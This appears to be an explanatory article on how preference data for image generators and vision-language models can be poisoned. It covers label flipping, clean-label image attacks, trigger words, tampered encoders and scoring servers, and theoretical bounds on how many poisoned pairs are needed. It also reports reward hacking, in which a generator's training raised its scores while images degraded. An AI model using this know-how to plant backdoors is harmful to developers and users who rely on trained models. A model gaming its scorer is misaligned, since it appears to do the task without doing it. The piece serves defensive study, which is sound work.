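# Security risks of preference learning from image and text feedback

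## How models learn from ratings of images and text

Preference learning is a stage of AI training in which a model learns from judgments about which of two outputs is better. It usually comes last, after the model has learned from a very large collection of images and text and from a smaller set of good examples. Developers use it to train image generators, which turn a text prompt into an image, and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The judgments may come from people, other AI systems, or both.

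The technique came to image generation from chatbots. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023. For five of them, all from August 2025 or later, the developers reported training on human preferences. The developers of five older generators did not report any such training, and the researchers could not tell whether the other four, which include OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4, were trained this way.

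Anyone who can influence the judgments, the outputs being judged or the models that score those outputs may be able to steer the trained model. How they could do so depends on the steps by which a single judgment changes the model.

### From a judgment to a preference pair

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two outputs, and a label that marks one output as chosen and the other as rejected. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a public web app. A user types a prompt, such as "a cat reading a newspaper", gets two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The app logs the prompt, the images and the choice, then replaces the rejected image with a new one for the next comparison. The training set held 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users, or about 133 per user.

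Other teams pay for their labels. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data company to rank four to nine images for each prompt, and inspectors checked the work. The team then split each ranking into pairs, so one person's ranking of nine images for one prompt can contribute as many as 36 comparisons to the training set.

In preference data for a vision-language model, the image is part of the input, and the judge compares two text answers. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses examples such as a photograph of a blue car with the question "What color is the car?", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "red". In data for an image generator, the judge compares images that are the model's outputs. An attacker who can alter only images therefore tampers with the input in vision-language data and with the outputs in image-generator data.

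Honest annotators often disagree. In Xu and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A single label that looks wrong is therefore weak evidence of tampering, which makes a dishonest annotator somewhat harder to detect.

### Feedback from AI systems

Collecting human comparisons is slow (Xu and colleagues needed two months for their 136,892 pairs), so developers give part of the work to AI judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to rate or compare outputs. In one simple method, developers ask a model whether a picture shows what the prompt describes and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) lists this method among the public scorers.

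In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined human and AI feedback to train an image generator. Most of the team works at Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the outputs of competing models. The team trained one scorer on about 5 million of those votes. They also used a Gemini model to turn 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions about what each image should contain. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered them for every image the generator produced in training, and the share of positive answers became another score. The generator learned from both scores and a penalty for unwanted additions. In a pipeline like this, an attacker could manipulate at least two sources of feedback, the human votes and the model that answers the questions.

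### The first route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give an output a score that predicts human preference. Call the score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

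probability(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) starts from this model for images, and text models use the same one.

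Suppose the reward model gives the chosen image a 2 and the rejected image a 1. The gap is 1, the predicted preference is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Training on this pair widens the gap a little. If an attacker flips the label, the model's scores stay the same, but the image it rates higher now counts as the rejected one. The gap becomes −1, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together and eventually reverses their order.

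At a score gap of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the flipped one, so a flipped pair shifts the scores about 2.7 times as much as an honest pair. Honest pairs can still outweigh flipped ones if there are enough of them. The two balance only when 27% of the labels on comparable pairs are wrong. But an attacker who targets only prompts that mention fruit, for example, competes mainly with the honest pairs about fruit, and a large general dataset may contain few of those.

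With the reward model in hand, the developer turns to the policy, the model that is learning to produce preferred outputs. The policy generates outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each output against others for the same prompt. The full objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for language models, is the expected reward minus a penalty:

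maximise: average reward − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the constant β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

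People's ratings are used once, to train the reward model, which then scores new outputs in each round of training. Duan and colleagues argue that a small bias in the scores therefore grows as training continues. This process can reinforce only outputs that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

### The second route: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the objective above and noted that its best solution has a known form. If π₀ is the starting model, the ideal policy π gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(output) × e^(r(output)/β). Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy:

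r(output) = β log [π(output)/π₀(output)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains goes into the reward-model loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The reward is now implicit in the policy, and it is high for outputs that the policy has become more likely to produce than the starting model was. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the implicit rewards in every pair differ by 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates coming from pairs whose implicit rewards are currently in the wrong order. The earlier arithmetic for a flipped label still applies, but the mistake now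 affects the policy directly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the probability that a model assigns to each output, so it has to be adapted for image generators. Most of them make a picture by removing noise over many steps, which makes the probability of the finished image hard to compute. Diffusion-DPO instead uses a measure of how well the model removes noise from each of the two images being compared.

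The routes overlap because developers also use reward models to score candidate images and build DPO pairs from the scores, as *Follow-Your-Preference* describes. A corrupted reward model can then distort a policy that is never trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why many image reward models sit on a frozen encoder

A reward model for images has to recognise what is in a picture before it can score it, and a hundred thousand preference pairs are too few to learn that from scratch. Developers therefore start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. CLIP, the most popular encoder, learned from captioned images to produce similar numbers for a picture and its caption. BLIP is a related model that can also process image and text together. Developers then add a small network that turns the encoder's numbers into a score.

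An encoder is frozen if preference training does not update it. Freezing saves computation and can improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that their BLIP-based model quickly overfitted, memorising its training pairs and doing worse on new ones. They got the best results with 70% of its transformer layers frozen.

Freezing the encoder also helps an attacker. CLIP and BLIP are public, so anyone can download them and compute how they represent a given image. If training doesn't change the encoder, it will represent the image the same way inside the finished reward model. Duan and colleagues built their attack on this property. They claim that most reward models for image generators use frozen or partly frozen encoders, but this fits some well-known scorers better than others. Kirstain and colleagues updated CLIP when they trained their scorer, PickScore. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang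 and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift from CLIP to larger vision-language models, and *EditReward* (2025), a scorer for edited images, trains every parameter of such a model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* and *DiT-Reward* (2026) each present a scorer built from the internals of an image generator.

An updated encoder may still be similar enough to its public starting point that an attacker's calculations on the public version work on it, at least partly. DPO does not remove the issue either, because many image generators contain their own frozen encoder, which compresses images into the form the generator uses.

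### The vocabulary of poisoning

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of training pairs that are poisoned. It can mislead if the size of the training set isn't given, since 2% of 5,000 pairs is 100 pairs, while 2% of Arena's 5 million votes is 100,000 votes.

In a label-controlled attack, the attacker decides which output counts as preferred. In one example from Duan and colleagues, a prompt that mentions fruit is paired with a chosen image that contains strawberries and a rejected image that does not. Enough such pairs teach the model to generate strawberries when a prompt mentions fruit. The word "fruit" is the trigger, which is the term for a word, phrase or image feature that activates the planted behaviour. The model should behave normally on other prompts, which makes the change hard to notice.

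In a clean-label attack, every preference label is one an honest annotator would give. The attacker submits images or texts but does not label them, so the attack must be in the material itself, for example in changes to an image that people overlook but that alter the encoder's output. Rechecking the labels would not expose the attack, because the labels are correct.

Attackers also differ in whether they can inspect the relevant model's parameters and calculate with them (white-box knowledge) or not (black-box knowledge). In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the label-controlled attacker has black-box knowledge, while the clean-label attacker needs white-box access to the encoder. Jian and Yang likewise assume that their attacker can download the model that the victim will train. Attackers with less control over the labels know more about the model, and public model weights make that knowledge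 easy to get.

Some attacks have no trigger, so nobody has to add anything to the question or the picture when the model is in use. For example, Jian and Yang want the trained model to call red cars blue in ordinary photographs.

### Poisoned scorers and honest scorers

A scorer can also fail without any poisoning. Ban and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, against their Arena reward model and, separately, against PickScore. In both runs the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They saw reward models encourage garbled text that no one had requested, and a drift towards photorealism even where the prompt asked for a cartoon. This is usually called reward hacking, and it can happen without an attacker because training reinforces outputs that score well, including those that exploit the scorer's flaws.

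A person can exploit the same weak spots on purpose by submitting an image that an honestly trained scorer or AI judge overrates. This deceives the scorer without changing its parameters, whereas poisoning changes what the scorer or the policy has learned. A search for tampered training pairs can therefore find poisoning, but not the deception of a scorer trained on honest data. Deception becomes poisoning if a deceived AI judge labels preference pairs and a developer trains on them.

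### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical results give the amount of poisoned feedback that an attacker needs under stated assumptions, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions. Poisoning experiments show that an attack works on a particular model with a particular dataset and poison rate. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trained model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. In most of these experiments, the researchers add the poisoned pairs to the training set themselves, so a high success rate does not show whether an outsider could have added them. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this, calling access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

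Tests on reward models and AI judges trained on honest data reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use without changing that data. Records from voting sites, rating systems and annotation companies can document people manipulating feedback in practice, which helps show whether attackers can get access to it, but a manipulated vote does not necessarily change a model. Tests of defences measure how many attacks a method stops and how much honest data it discards. A method that works against known attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

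## Which stages of the pipeline are exposed

Developers' technical reports and papers describing public datasets record who writes the prompts, who rates the outputs and which models score them. They show who could tamper with the feedback, but rarely whether anyone has tried.

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators, five of which have reported preference training: Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image Turbo, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 and Meituan's LongCat-Image. These five include every surveyed model with a public technical report released since August 2025. The survey lists no method for Seedream 4.0. The other four combine DPO with a version of GRPO. HunyuanImage 3.0 also uses SRPO, and LongCat-Image also uses MPO.

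The five models with no reported preference training are SDXL, DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 Kontext, released between July 2023 and May 2025. It is unclear whether Imagen 4, Flux.2, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 had such training.

Duan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, in which they include DPO, has become standard. That is plausible, but the survey covers only a sample, and all five positive cases come from Chinese companies that publish detailed reports. The four unclear cases come from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. The trend may therefore partly reflect what companies publish. Alibaba has continued to publish its methods. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward models built from several sets of human ratings, followed by GRPO.

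### Who could change what

The table follows feedback through the pipeline, from the first prompt to the ratings users give after release. It lists what each group, including employees, could do in principle. Outsiders would first have to obtain an employee's access to do what employees can.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | How the change would reach the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
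| Prompts and images | Contributors to public datasets; suppliers of images | The topics covered; details of an image | Annotators judge the altered material, and the resulting pairs enter training |
| Human annotation | Annotators and the firms that employ them | Choices, rankings and scores | False labels train the reward model or, in DPO, the policy itself |
| Quality control | Inspectors and platform staff | Which labels and annotators remain | False labels stay in the data, or honest ones drop out |
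| AI-generated preferences | Suppliers of outputs; the AI judge's provider; staff who write its instructions | The judge's verdicts | The verdicts become preference pairs or rewards |
| Pretrained encoders and open reward models | Publishers and hosts of model files; contributors to their training data | How a model represents or scores an image | Developers build the altered model into their own pipeline |
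| Reward-model training | The developer's staff | The data mix; the finished scorer | Biased scores steer reinforcement learning |
| Policy training | The developer's staff; operators of scoring servers | Scores, weights given to each score, saved models | The next update uses the changed values |
| Filtering | Staff who set the rules; anyone who has influenced the scorer behind a filter | Which prompts and pairs remain | Poisoned examples make up more of the data |
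| User ratings after release | Anyone who can vote | Votes | The developer trains on the votes or uses them to choose a version |

### Prompts and images

Preference datasets often start with material from strangers. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took the prompts and images from DiffusionDB, an open collection of real users' prompts. They selected 10,000 prompts, which gave 177,304 candidate pairs. The people who wrote those prompts influenced the preference data without any contact with the researchers.

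Other developers take only the prompts from outside. According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's team took prompts from user queries in public datasets, cleaned them, and generated six images for each. This limits clean-label attackers, who need to get an altered image in front of the annotators and can't do so by writing prompts alone if the developer generates every image.

*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes some prompts that come with a "gold" reference image. If the model's images differ too much from the gold image, annotators mark the worst one as rejected, and the gold image can serve as the chosen one. Anyone who could add a picture to the gold images could therefore easily get it into training. The team does not explain where the gold images came from.

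Attackers could also reach a preference dataset through images generated by other companies' models. The training images in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) came from four image generators and from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. A company whose generator supplies images for someone else's dataset controls those images completely, but it would have to tamper with its own product to attack the dataset.

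Preference data for vision-language models may be easier for an attacker to reach. Jian and Yang consider a developer who combines preference data from several sources, some of them external. Their attacker can contribute complete pairs but cannot alter the developer's existing data. This setup reasonably describes pooled public data, but it does not fit a developer who produces all the data in-house.

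### Annotators and the checks on them

The size of the workforce affects how much of the data one dishonest annotator can corrupt. *Human Preference Score v2* used 57 contractors, 50 to label images and seven to check quality. If the 50 shared the work equally, each supplied 2% of the labels. The average Pick-a-Pic user supplied about 0.02% of that dataset's labels.

Duan and colleagues used a poison rate of 2% in most of their experiments. One contractor in a team of 50 could in principle reach that rate, but only by falsifying every label, which inspectors might notice. The contractor also could not choose which images to compare, and only a few of the pairs would concern any particular topic. A group of annotators or a manager at the annotation firm could do more.

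The rating format also affects exposure. Qwen-Image's annotators picked the best and worst of several images. Meituan's annotators scored each image from 1 to 5. The team discarded the 3s, treated the 4s and 5s as positive examples, and paired them with the 1s and 2s. An annotator who changes a single score from 2 to 4 therefore moves an image from the rejected side to the chosen side, possibly in several pairs.

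A newer pipeline trains its reward models directly on human scores. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026; a different Xu from the ImageReward study's) compared reward models trained on pairs with ones trained on individual scores, and preferred the images that resulted from using the second kind. The training loss is (R − y)², summed over all images, where R is the reward model's score and y is the human score.

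This loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average rating. Suppose honest annotators give a certain kind of image a 2, and an attacker makes a fraction p of its ratings 5. The best prediction becomes 2 + 3p, so 10% false ratings raise it from 2 to 2.3. To push it above the score of images that honest annotators give a 4, the attacker would have to supply more than two-thirds of the ratings. An attacker can therefore shift a score slightly much more easily than reverse a clear preference, though a slight shift may be enough when images are otherwise about equally good.

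Crowdsourcing firms try to catch dishonest or careless annotators. Rapidata's platform, for example, can test annotators on questions with known answers and give each person a trust score. Duan and colleagues trained on a public Rapidata dataset of 44,900 human comparisons of images from Flux 2 Pro and 18 other generators. An attacker would need about 900 pairs to poison 2% of that dataset.

Those tests should catch people who click at random. They are weaker against someone who usually answers honestly but cheats on one topic, since few test questions are likely to cover it. They also do not help against clean-label pairs, which honest annotators label as the attacker wants without losing any trust. The staff who write the test questions have more power than any annotator, because false answers in the test would lead the platform to penalise honest people.

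*Human Preference Score v2* acknowledges that taste has no fixed standard for accepting or rejecting a label. Inspectors can more easily check whether an image contains the requested number of cats than whether a face is attractive. Yet Qwen-Image-2.0-RL used a separate reward model for portraits, for which annotators rated facial attractiveness.

### Preferences from AI judges

In some datasets, no human chooses between outputs. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced VisionPrefer, a dataset in which a model that reads images and text makes the comparisons. The researchers used it to train image generators with DPO. In human evaluations on three sets of prompts, those generators won or tied more than half of their comparisons with generators trained on human preferences.

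In *RPO* (2025), a vision-language model suggests how to improve an image, an editing model makes the change, and a reward model or AI judge selects the edited image or the original as the chosen example. In a test on 16,000 images, about 60% of the edited versions scored higher than the originals. An image that deceives the scorer could become a chosen example without any person looking at it.

AI judges also supply rewards directly. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a method for teaching vision-language models to reason about safety, used Qwen3-VL-32B to judge whether answers were successful, safe and helpful, and whether they used tools validly. The semantic score, which covers the answer's content, makes up 70% of the reward, and format and depth make up the other 30%. Because Qwen3-VL-32B is public, attackers can look for its weaknesses on their own computers. One weakness may already be known.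 *Trust Your Critic* (2026) reports that general-purpose Qwen3-VL models often missed small changes when judging image edits and gave scores that were too high.

A pipeline that uses AI judges may still depend on people. Duan and colleagues cite Qwen-Image-2.0-RL as a system that uses AI judges instead of human rankings. Its scorers are vision-language models, but Xu and colleagues at Qwen trained them on human ratings, so annotators can still influence the scores. In a pipeline without annotators, Duan and colleagues' clean-label attack would work only if the AI judge chose their altered images, which they did not test.

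### Encoders and reward models from outside

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model before the developer downloads it. Yang, He and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on CLIP in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned the public model on captioned images, including 125 poisoned pairs (0.08% of the set) that matched captions about sheep with a single picture of an aeroplane.

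When the poisoned model was used as an image search engine, the aeroplane picture appeared among the first five results for more than 90% of new captions about sheep, compared with about 3% for randomly selected captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before. The attacker in this study did not know the model's design or control its training, and only needed the developer to collect the poisoned pairs, for example from social media.

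Yang and colleagues tested image search and did not train a reward model or an image generator on the poisoned encoder. A false association between "sheep" and aeroplanes could persist in a reward model built on that encoder, especially if the developer freezes it. But training on unpoisoned preference pairs might keep the association from affecting the reward model's scores. The attack would not affect a developer who downloads the original CLIP from a trustworthy source.

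Some vision-language models are also trained with frozen components. *SaFeR-ToolKit* froze the image encoder and the layer connecting it to the language model during both supervised training and DPO, so attackers can exploit the frozen encoder in the same way as one in an image scorer.

Finished reward models spread in the same way. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) lists several that developers can reuse, including ImageReward, HPS, PickScore and UnifiedReward, and proposes such models for image editing as well as generation. Anyone who publishes a popular reward model, or uploads an altered copy under a similar name, could affect many policies. Developers can reduce the risk from altered copies by checking that a file matches the publisher's original, but this check would not reveal poisoned pairs in the publisher's training data.

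### Inside the training run

Developers often combine several reward models, which limits what an attacker gains by corrupting one. Xu and colleagues at Qwen used separate scorers for how well an image matches the prompt, how attractive it is, and how realistic people look. In GRPO, they compared each image with others for the same prompt:

advantage = sum over all scorers of weight × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

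Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing each scorer's scores by their standard deviation puts all scorers on the same scale, so a corrupted scorer's influence depends on its weight, and it cannot dominate by giving enormous scores. The portrait scorer has more weight on portrait prompts, so an attacker interested in portraits would gain more by corrupting that scorer.

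The same division makes tiny differences matter. Suppose a scorer gives three images a 3.00 and a fourth, which contains the attacker's chosen object, a 3.04. The fourth image's normalised score is 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 1, 1, 1 and 5. In practice images differ in many ways, and those differences would usually outweigh a bias of 0.04. But where images would otherwise score almost the same, a slight bias can decide which of them training reinforces.

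Attackers could also interfere with the scores themselves. Qwen's reward models run on remote servers, which receive images from the training system and return scores over a network. Someone who controls such a server could change the scores without altering any preference pairs, so an audit of the training data would not reveal the change. The natural defence is ordinary computer security, such as access controls and signed messages.

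The choice of algorithm may also affect exposure. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes SRPO as a method that uses differentiable rewards. Training can then follow the changes to an image that would raise its score, instead of only comparing finished images. A biased scorer might therefore teach the policy behaviour that it would rarely produce by chance.

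After reinforcement learning, the Qwen team trained a final model to imitate two specialised models, one for image generation and one for editing. This step used no reward model, but if poisoned feedback had already changed one of the specialised models, the final model could learn the changed behaviour from it.

### Filters can help an attacker

Developers filter preference data mainly to improve quality, and an attacker's examples may pass these filters. Meituan's team discarded images with middling scores, which left pairs with a clear winner. Duan and colleagues also designed their poisoned pairs to have a clear winner, by pairing a good-looking image with a visibly worse one.

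Meituan also tried skipping "dirty" data based on the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model. This could catch some false labels, which tend to produce larger updates, but it would work poorly at the start of DPO, when every pair has the same weight. A clean-label pair might not have an unusually large gradient.

A filter that depends on a poisoned scorer can even favour poisoned material. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen team generated several images for each prompt, scored them, and kept only prompts whose best and worst scores were far apart. Suppose a poisoned scorer gives much higher scores to images with strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit. If only some of the images for such a prompt contain strawberries, the scores will spread out and the filter will be more likely to keep the prompt. Training on that prompt would then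 reinforce the attacker's bias.

### Votes from the public

Public voting sites give outsiders the easiest access, but votes affect training only if a developer trains on them, as Arena Intelligence did. On Alibaba's AI Arena, anyone can compare images from two anonymous models. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* presents these votes as an evaluation rather than training data, based on about 5,000 prompts and at least 10,000 comparisons per model. The site's operators promise to detect cheating but don't explain how.

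Manipulated votes that never enter a training set could still affect which version of a model a developer releases, but they would not teach any version a new trigger. Ratings that people give inside commercial products could have a more direct effect, but developers of closed models disclose little about whether they train on these ratings.

### Where the documents fall short

Annotators can enter false labels, because entering labels is their job. It is less clear whether an outsider can submit images, which the clean-label attack by Duan and colleagues requires. Their attack assumes that the developer collects preference data from public internet sources. But according to the Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image papers, annotators rate images that the developers have generated. Rapidata's crowd also rated images from known generators. To use the clean-label attack on such pipelines, someone would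 need to insert images before annotation, perhaps as an employee or a supplier.

Even detailed reports omit much of what a security assessment would need. Tencent's team used "an extensive corpus of paired data" in the first stage of DPO and a smaller, curated set in the second, but did not say who labelled either. It also described its reward models as proprietary, and although such models are harder to copy and study, they could still contain a public encoder. The developers could answer these questions from their own records if they tracked who supplied each image and label.

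## What theory says about how much poisoned feedback is needed

An attacker who can add preference pairs or change labels still has to add or change enough of them to affect the trained model. Theorists treat this as an optimisation problem. They start with a preference dataset, a training method and the policy the attacker wants, then look for the smallest number of added pairs or flipped labels that makes training end at or near that policy.

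Theoretical results give bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attack needs. An upper bound is a number of pairs that guarantees some attack will work. A lower bound is a number below which every attack fails, so only a lower bound can reassure a developer.

Researchers replace the neural network with a simpler model to make proofs tractable. A fixed function turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The policy is log-linear, meaning an output's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Training changes only the weights. The proofs usually also assume that the norm of each feature list (its length as a vector, written ‖·‖) is at most 1.

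### Adding pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who contributes complete pairs. This attacker knows the honest data and the training method, and can construct two outputs whose features differ in any chosen way. The attacker either writes the whole dataset or adds pairs to N honest ones.

If the attacker writes the whole dataset, no honest pair contradicts it. In RLHF, the only resistance during reward-model training is a penalty, (λ/2)‖ω‖², that keeps the reward model's weights ω small. Each pair pulls the weights towards the attacker's target ω†, but the pull weakens once the reward model agrees with the pair. If the target weights score the chosen output higher by t, the pull along ω† is t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at about 0.278 when t is 1.28. The attacker therefore needs no more than this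 many pairs, rounded up:

RLHF, no honest data: λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278

In DPO, the penalty keeps the policy's weights θ near their starting values θ₀, and similar reasoning gives a count that depends on how far the weights must move:

DPO, no honest data: λ(‖θ† − θ₀‖ − √ε)² / 0.278, rounded up to an even number

Here ε sets how closely the result must match the target. Nika and colleagues prove that this formula is both an upper and a lower bound, although the lower bound needs a looser tolerance. If λ = 1, the distance is 10 and the tolerance is ignored, the formula gives 360 pairs.

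When the dataset also contains N honest pairs, the upper bound for RLHF with one output per prompt becomes (λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖) / 0.278, which grows with N. The lower bound for DPO falls by N, because the honest pairs might already favour the attacker's target. With 10,000 honest pairs, the earlier lower bound of 360 becomes −9,640, which gives the developer no useful information. For a dataset the size of Pick-a-Pic, with λ = 1, the weights would have to move a distance of about 400 before the lower bound rose above zero.

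*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026; a different Yang from the encoder study's) cites these results as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. The theorems do not prove this, because the proportional growth appears only in the upper bounds. The claim is still plausible for most real data, since the attacker has to outweigh the combined effect of all the honest pairs that contradict the target.

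The attacks in the proofs also repeat identical pairs as often as necessary. A developer who removes duplicates would catch such an attack, but probably not one whose pairs vary slightly.

### Whether RLHF or DPO is easier to attack

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the starting policy. They base this on the ratio of their lower bound for DPO to their upper bound for RLHF.

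In the example above, with β = 0.1 and the same features and λ for both methods, DPO needs 360 pairs, while RLHF needs at most 4. RLHF needs fewer because a small β lets small rewards cause large changes in the policy. The reward model's weights only have to reach a norm of 1, while DPO has to move the policy's weights by 10.

But λ restrains different weights in the two methods, and there is no obvious reason to give it the same value in both. With λ = 100 in reward-model training, the RLHF figure would also be 360. The DPO loss given earlier, from Rafailov and colleagues, has no λ term. With just 100 honest pairs and λ back at 1, the bounds are at least 260 pairs for DPO and at most 722 for RLHF, so they no longer show which method is easier to attack. The comparison is therefore weak support for choosing DPO on security grounds.

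Nika and colleagues also analysed RLHF without the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The upper bound then grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of possible outputs. For an image generator, this product is so large that the bound is useless.

### Flipping labels

An annotator usually can't add pairs but can mislabel existing ones. Yang, Xu and Lai analysed this attack on log-linear DPO. Their main result concerns the gradient, the list of slopes that determines how training changes each weight.

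Let v be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one. A pair with its original label contributes −βsv to the gradient, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current policy. If the label is flipped, the pair contributes +β(1 − s)v instead. The difference is βv, which does not depend on s. In the earlier example with a score gap of 1, the slopes of 0.27 and 0.73 add up to 1, as they do at any gap. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, which an attacker can calculate before training begins.

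Training settles where the gradient is zero. Let g† be the gradient of the honest data, including any penalty, at the policy the attacker wants. To make training settle there, the shifts from all the flips have to add up to −g†. Features have a norm of at most 1, so v has a norm of at most 2 and one flip contributes at most 2β. This gives the lower bound:

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

Suppose the target gradient has a norm of 20 and β is 0.1. Each flip can cancel at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of 2, the minimum falls to 90.

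This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A hundred flips are enough only if every shift has the maximum size and points in exactly the right direction. If the target depends on colour and no pair in the dataset differs in colour, no number of flips will work. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset.

A developer can sometimes get a stronger guarantee from the same data. If the largest feature difference in the dataset is 0.5 instead of 2, the minimum in the example rises from 100 flips to 400. Yang and colleagues also use μ, the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

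‖g†‖² > (2β)² × (K + μK(K − 1))

With μ = 0.1, the example needs at least 312 flips. But two nearly identical comparisons, which large datasets probably contain, are enough to push μ close to 1 and bring the minimum back to about 100.

Halving β doubles the minimum only if g† stays the same, but the honest pairs' contribution to g† also contains a factor of β, so the formula is not a reason to lower β. That contribution is also a sum over pairs, so doubling a dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles it. If 100 flips were needed among 10,000 pairs, about 200 would be needed among 20,000, and the poison rate would stay at about 1%.

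Yang and colleagues tested their attack algorithms on text comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from a frozen language model. In one test they chose 7 of 50 labels, calculated the policy that flipping them would produce, and gave the algorithms that policy as the target. Both algorithms found those 7 flips, and the resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the honestly trained policy. This confirms the algebra, but the test guaranteed that a solution existed, and the poison rate was 14%. Defenders can also use the fixed shift. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses it to build versions of DPO that remove or down-weight the pairs whose flips could do the most damage.

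### Getting the same result with fewer flips

An attacker who already has a working set of label flips may be able to replace it with a smaller one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) showed how to find the smaller set for a reward model with fixed features.

Their method works because the trained reward model does not depend on every label separately. Suppose there is one feature, and three pairs differ in it by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the first two labels changes the total by as much as flipping the third, so one flip can replace two. With many features, the replacement has to match the original attack on each of them:

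Φ × (new label changes) = Φ × (original label changes)

Φ is a table with one column of feature differences per pair. If there are more pairs than features, many sets of label changes satisfy the equation, and standard optimisation software can find the one that changes the labels least. The proof assumes the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount. Real labels are binary, so the method rounds the answer and loses some accuracy.

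Kusaka and colleagues also give bounds on the minimum total label change an attack needs. If p is the part of the original label changes that affects the reward model, this minimum is at least ‖p‖² divided by the largest entry of p. In tests on artificial data, the original label changes could be reduced once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

They then tried the method on language models, starting from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 pairs, it cut the number of flips by 8% to 13%. On HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs, it cut them by 20% to 30%, lowering the poison rate to between 3.5% and 4%. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs.

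Using less poisoned feedback on HH-RLHF also weakened the attack. The largest reduction in feedback was for Phi-3.5-mini, where the original attack made answers 55% longer and the reduced one only 27%. But the method's main assumption is that features are fixed, and these experiments trained the whole model with DPO, so the method was still somewhat useful when that assumption did not hold.

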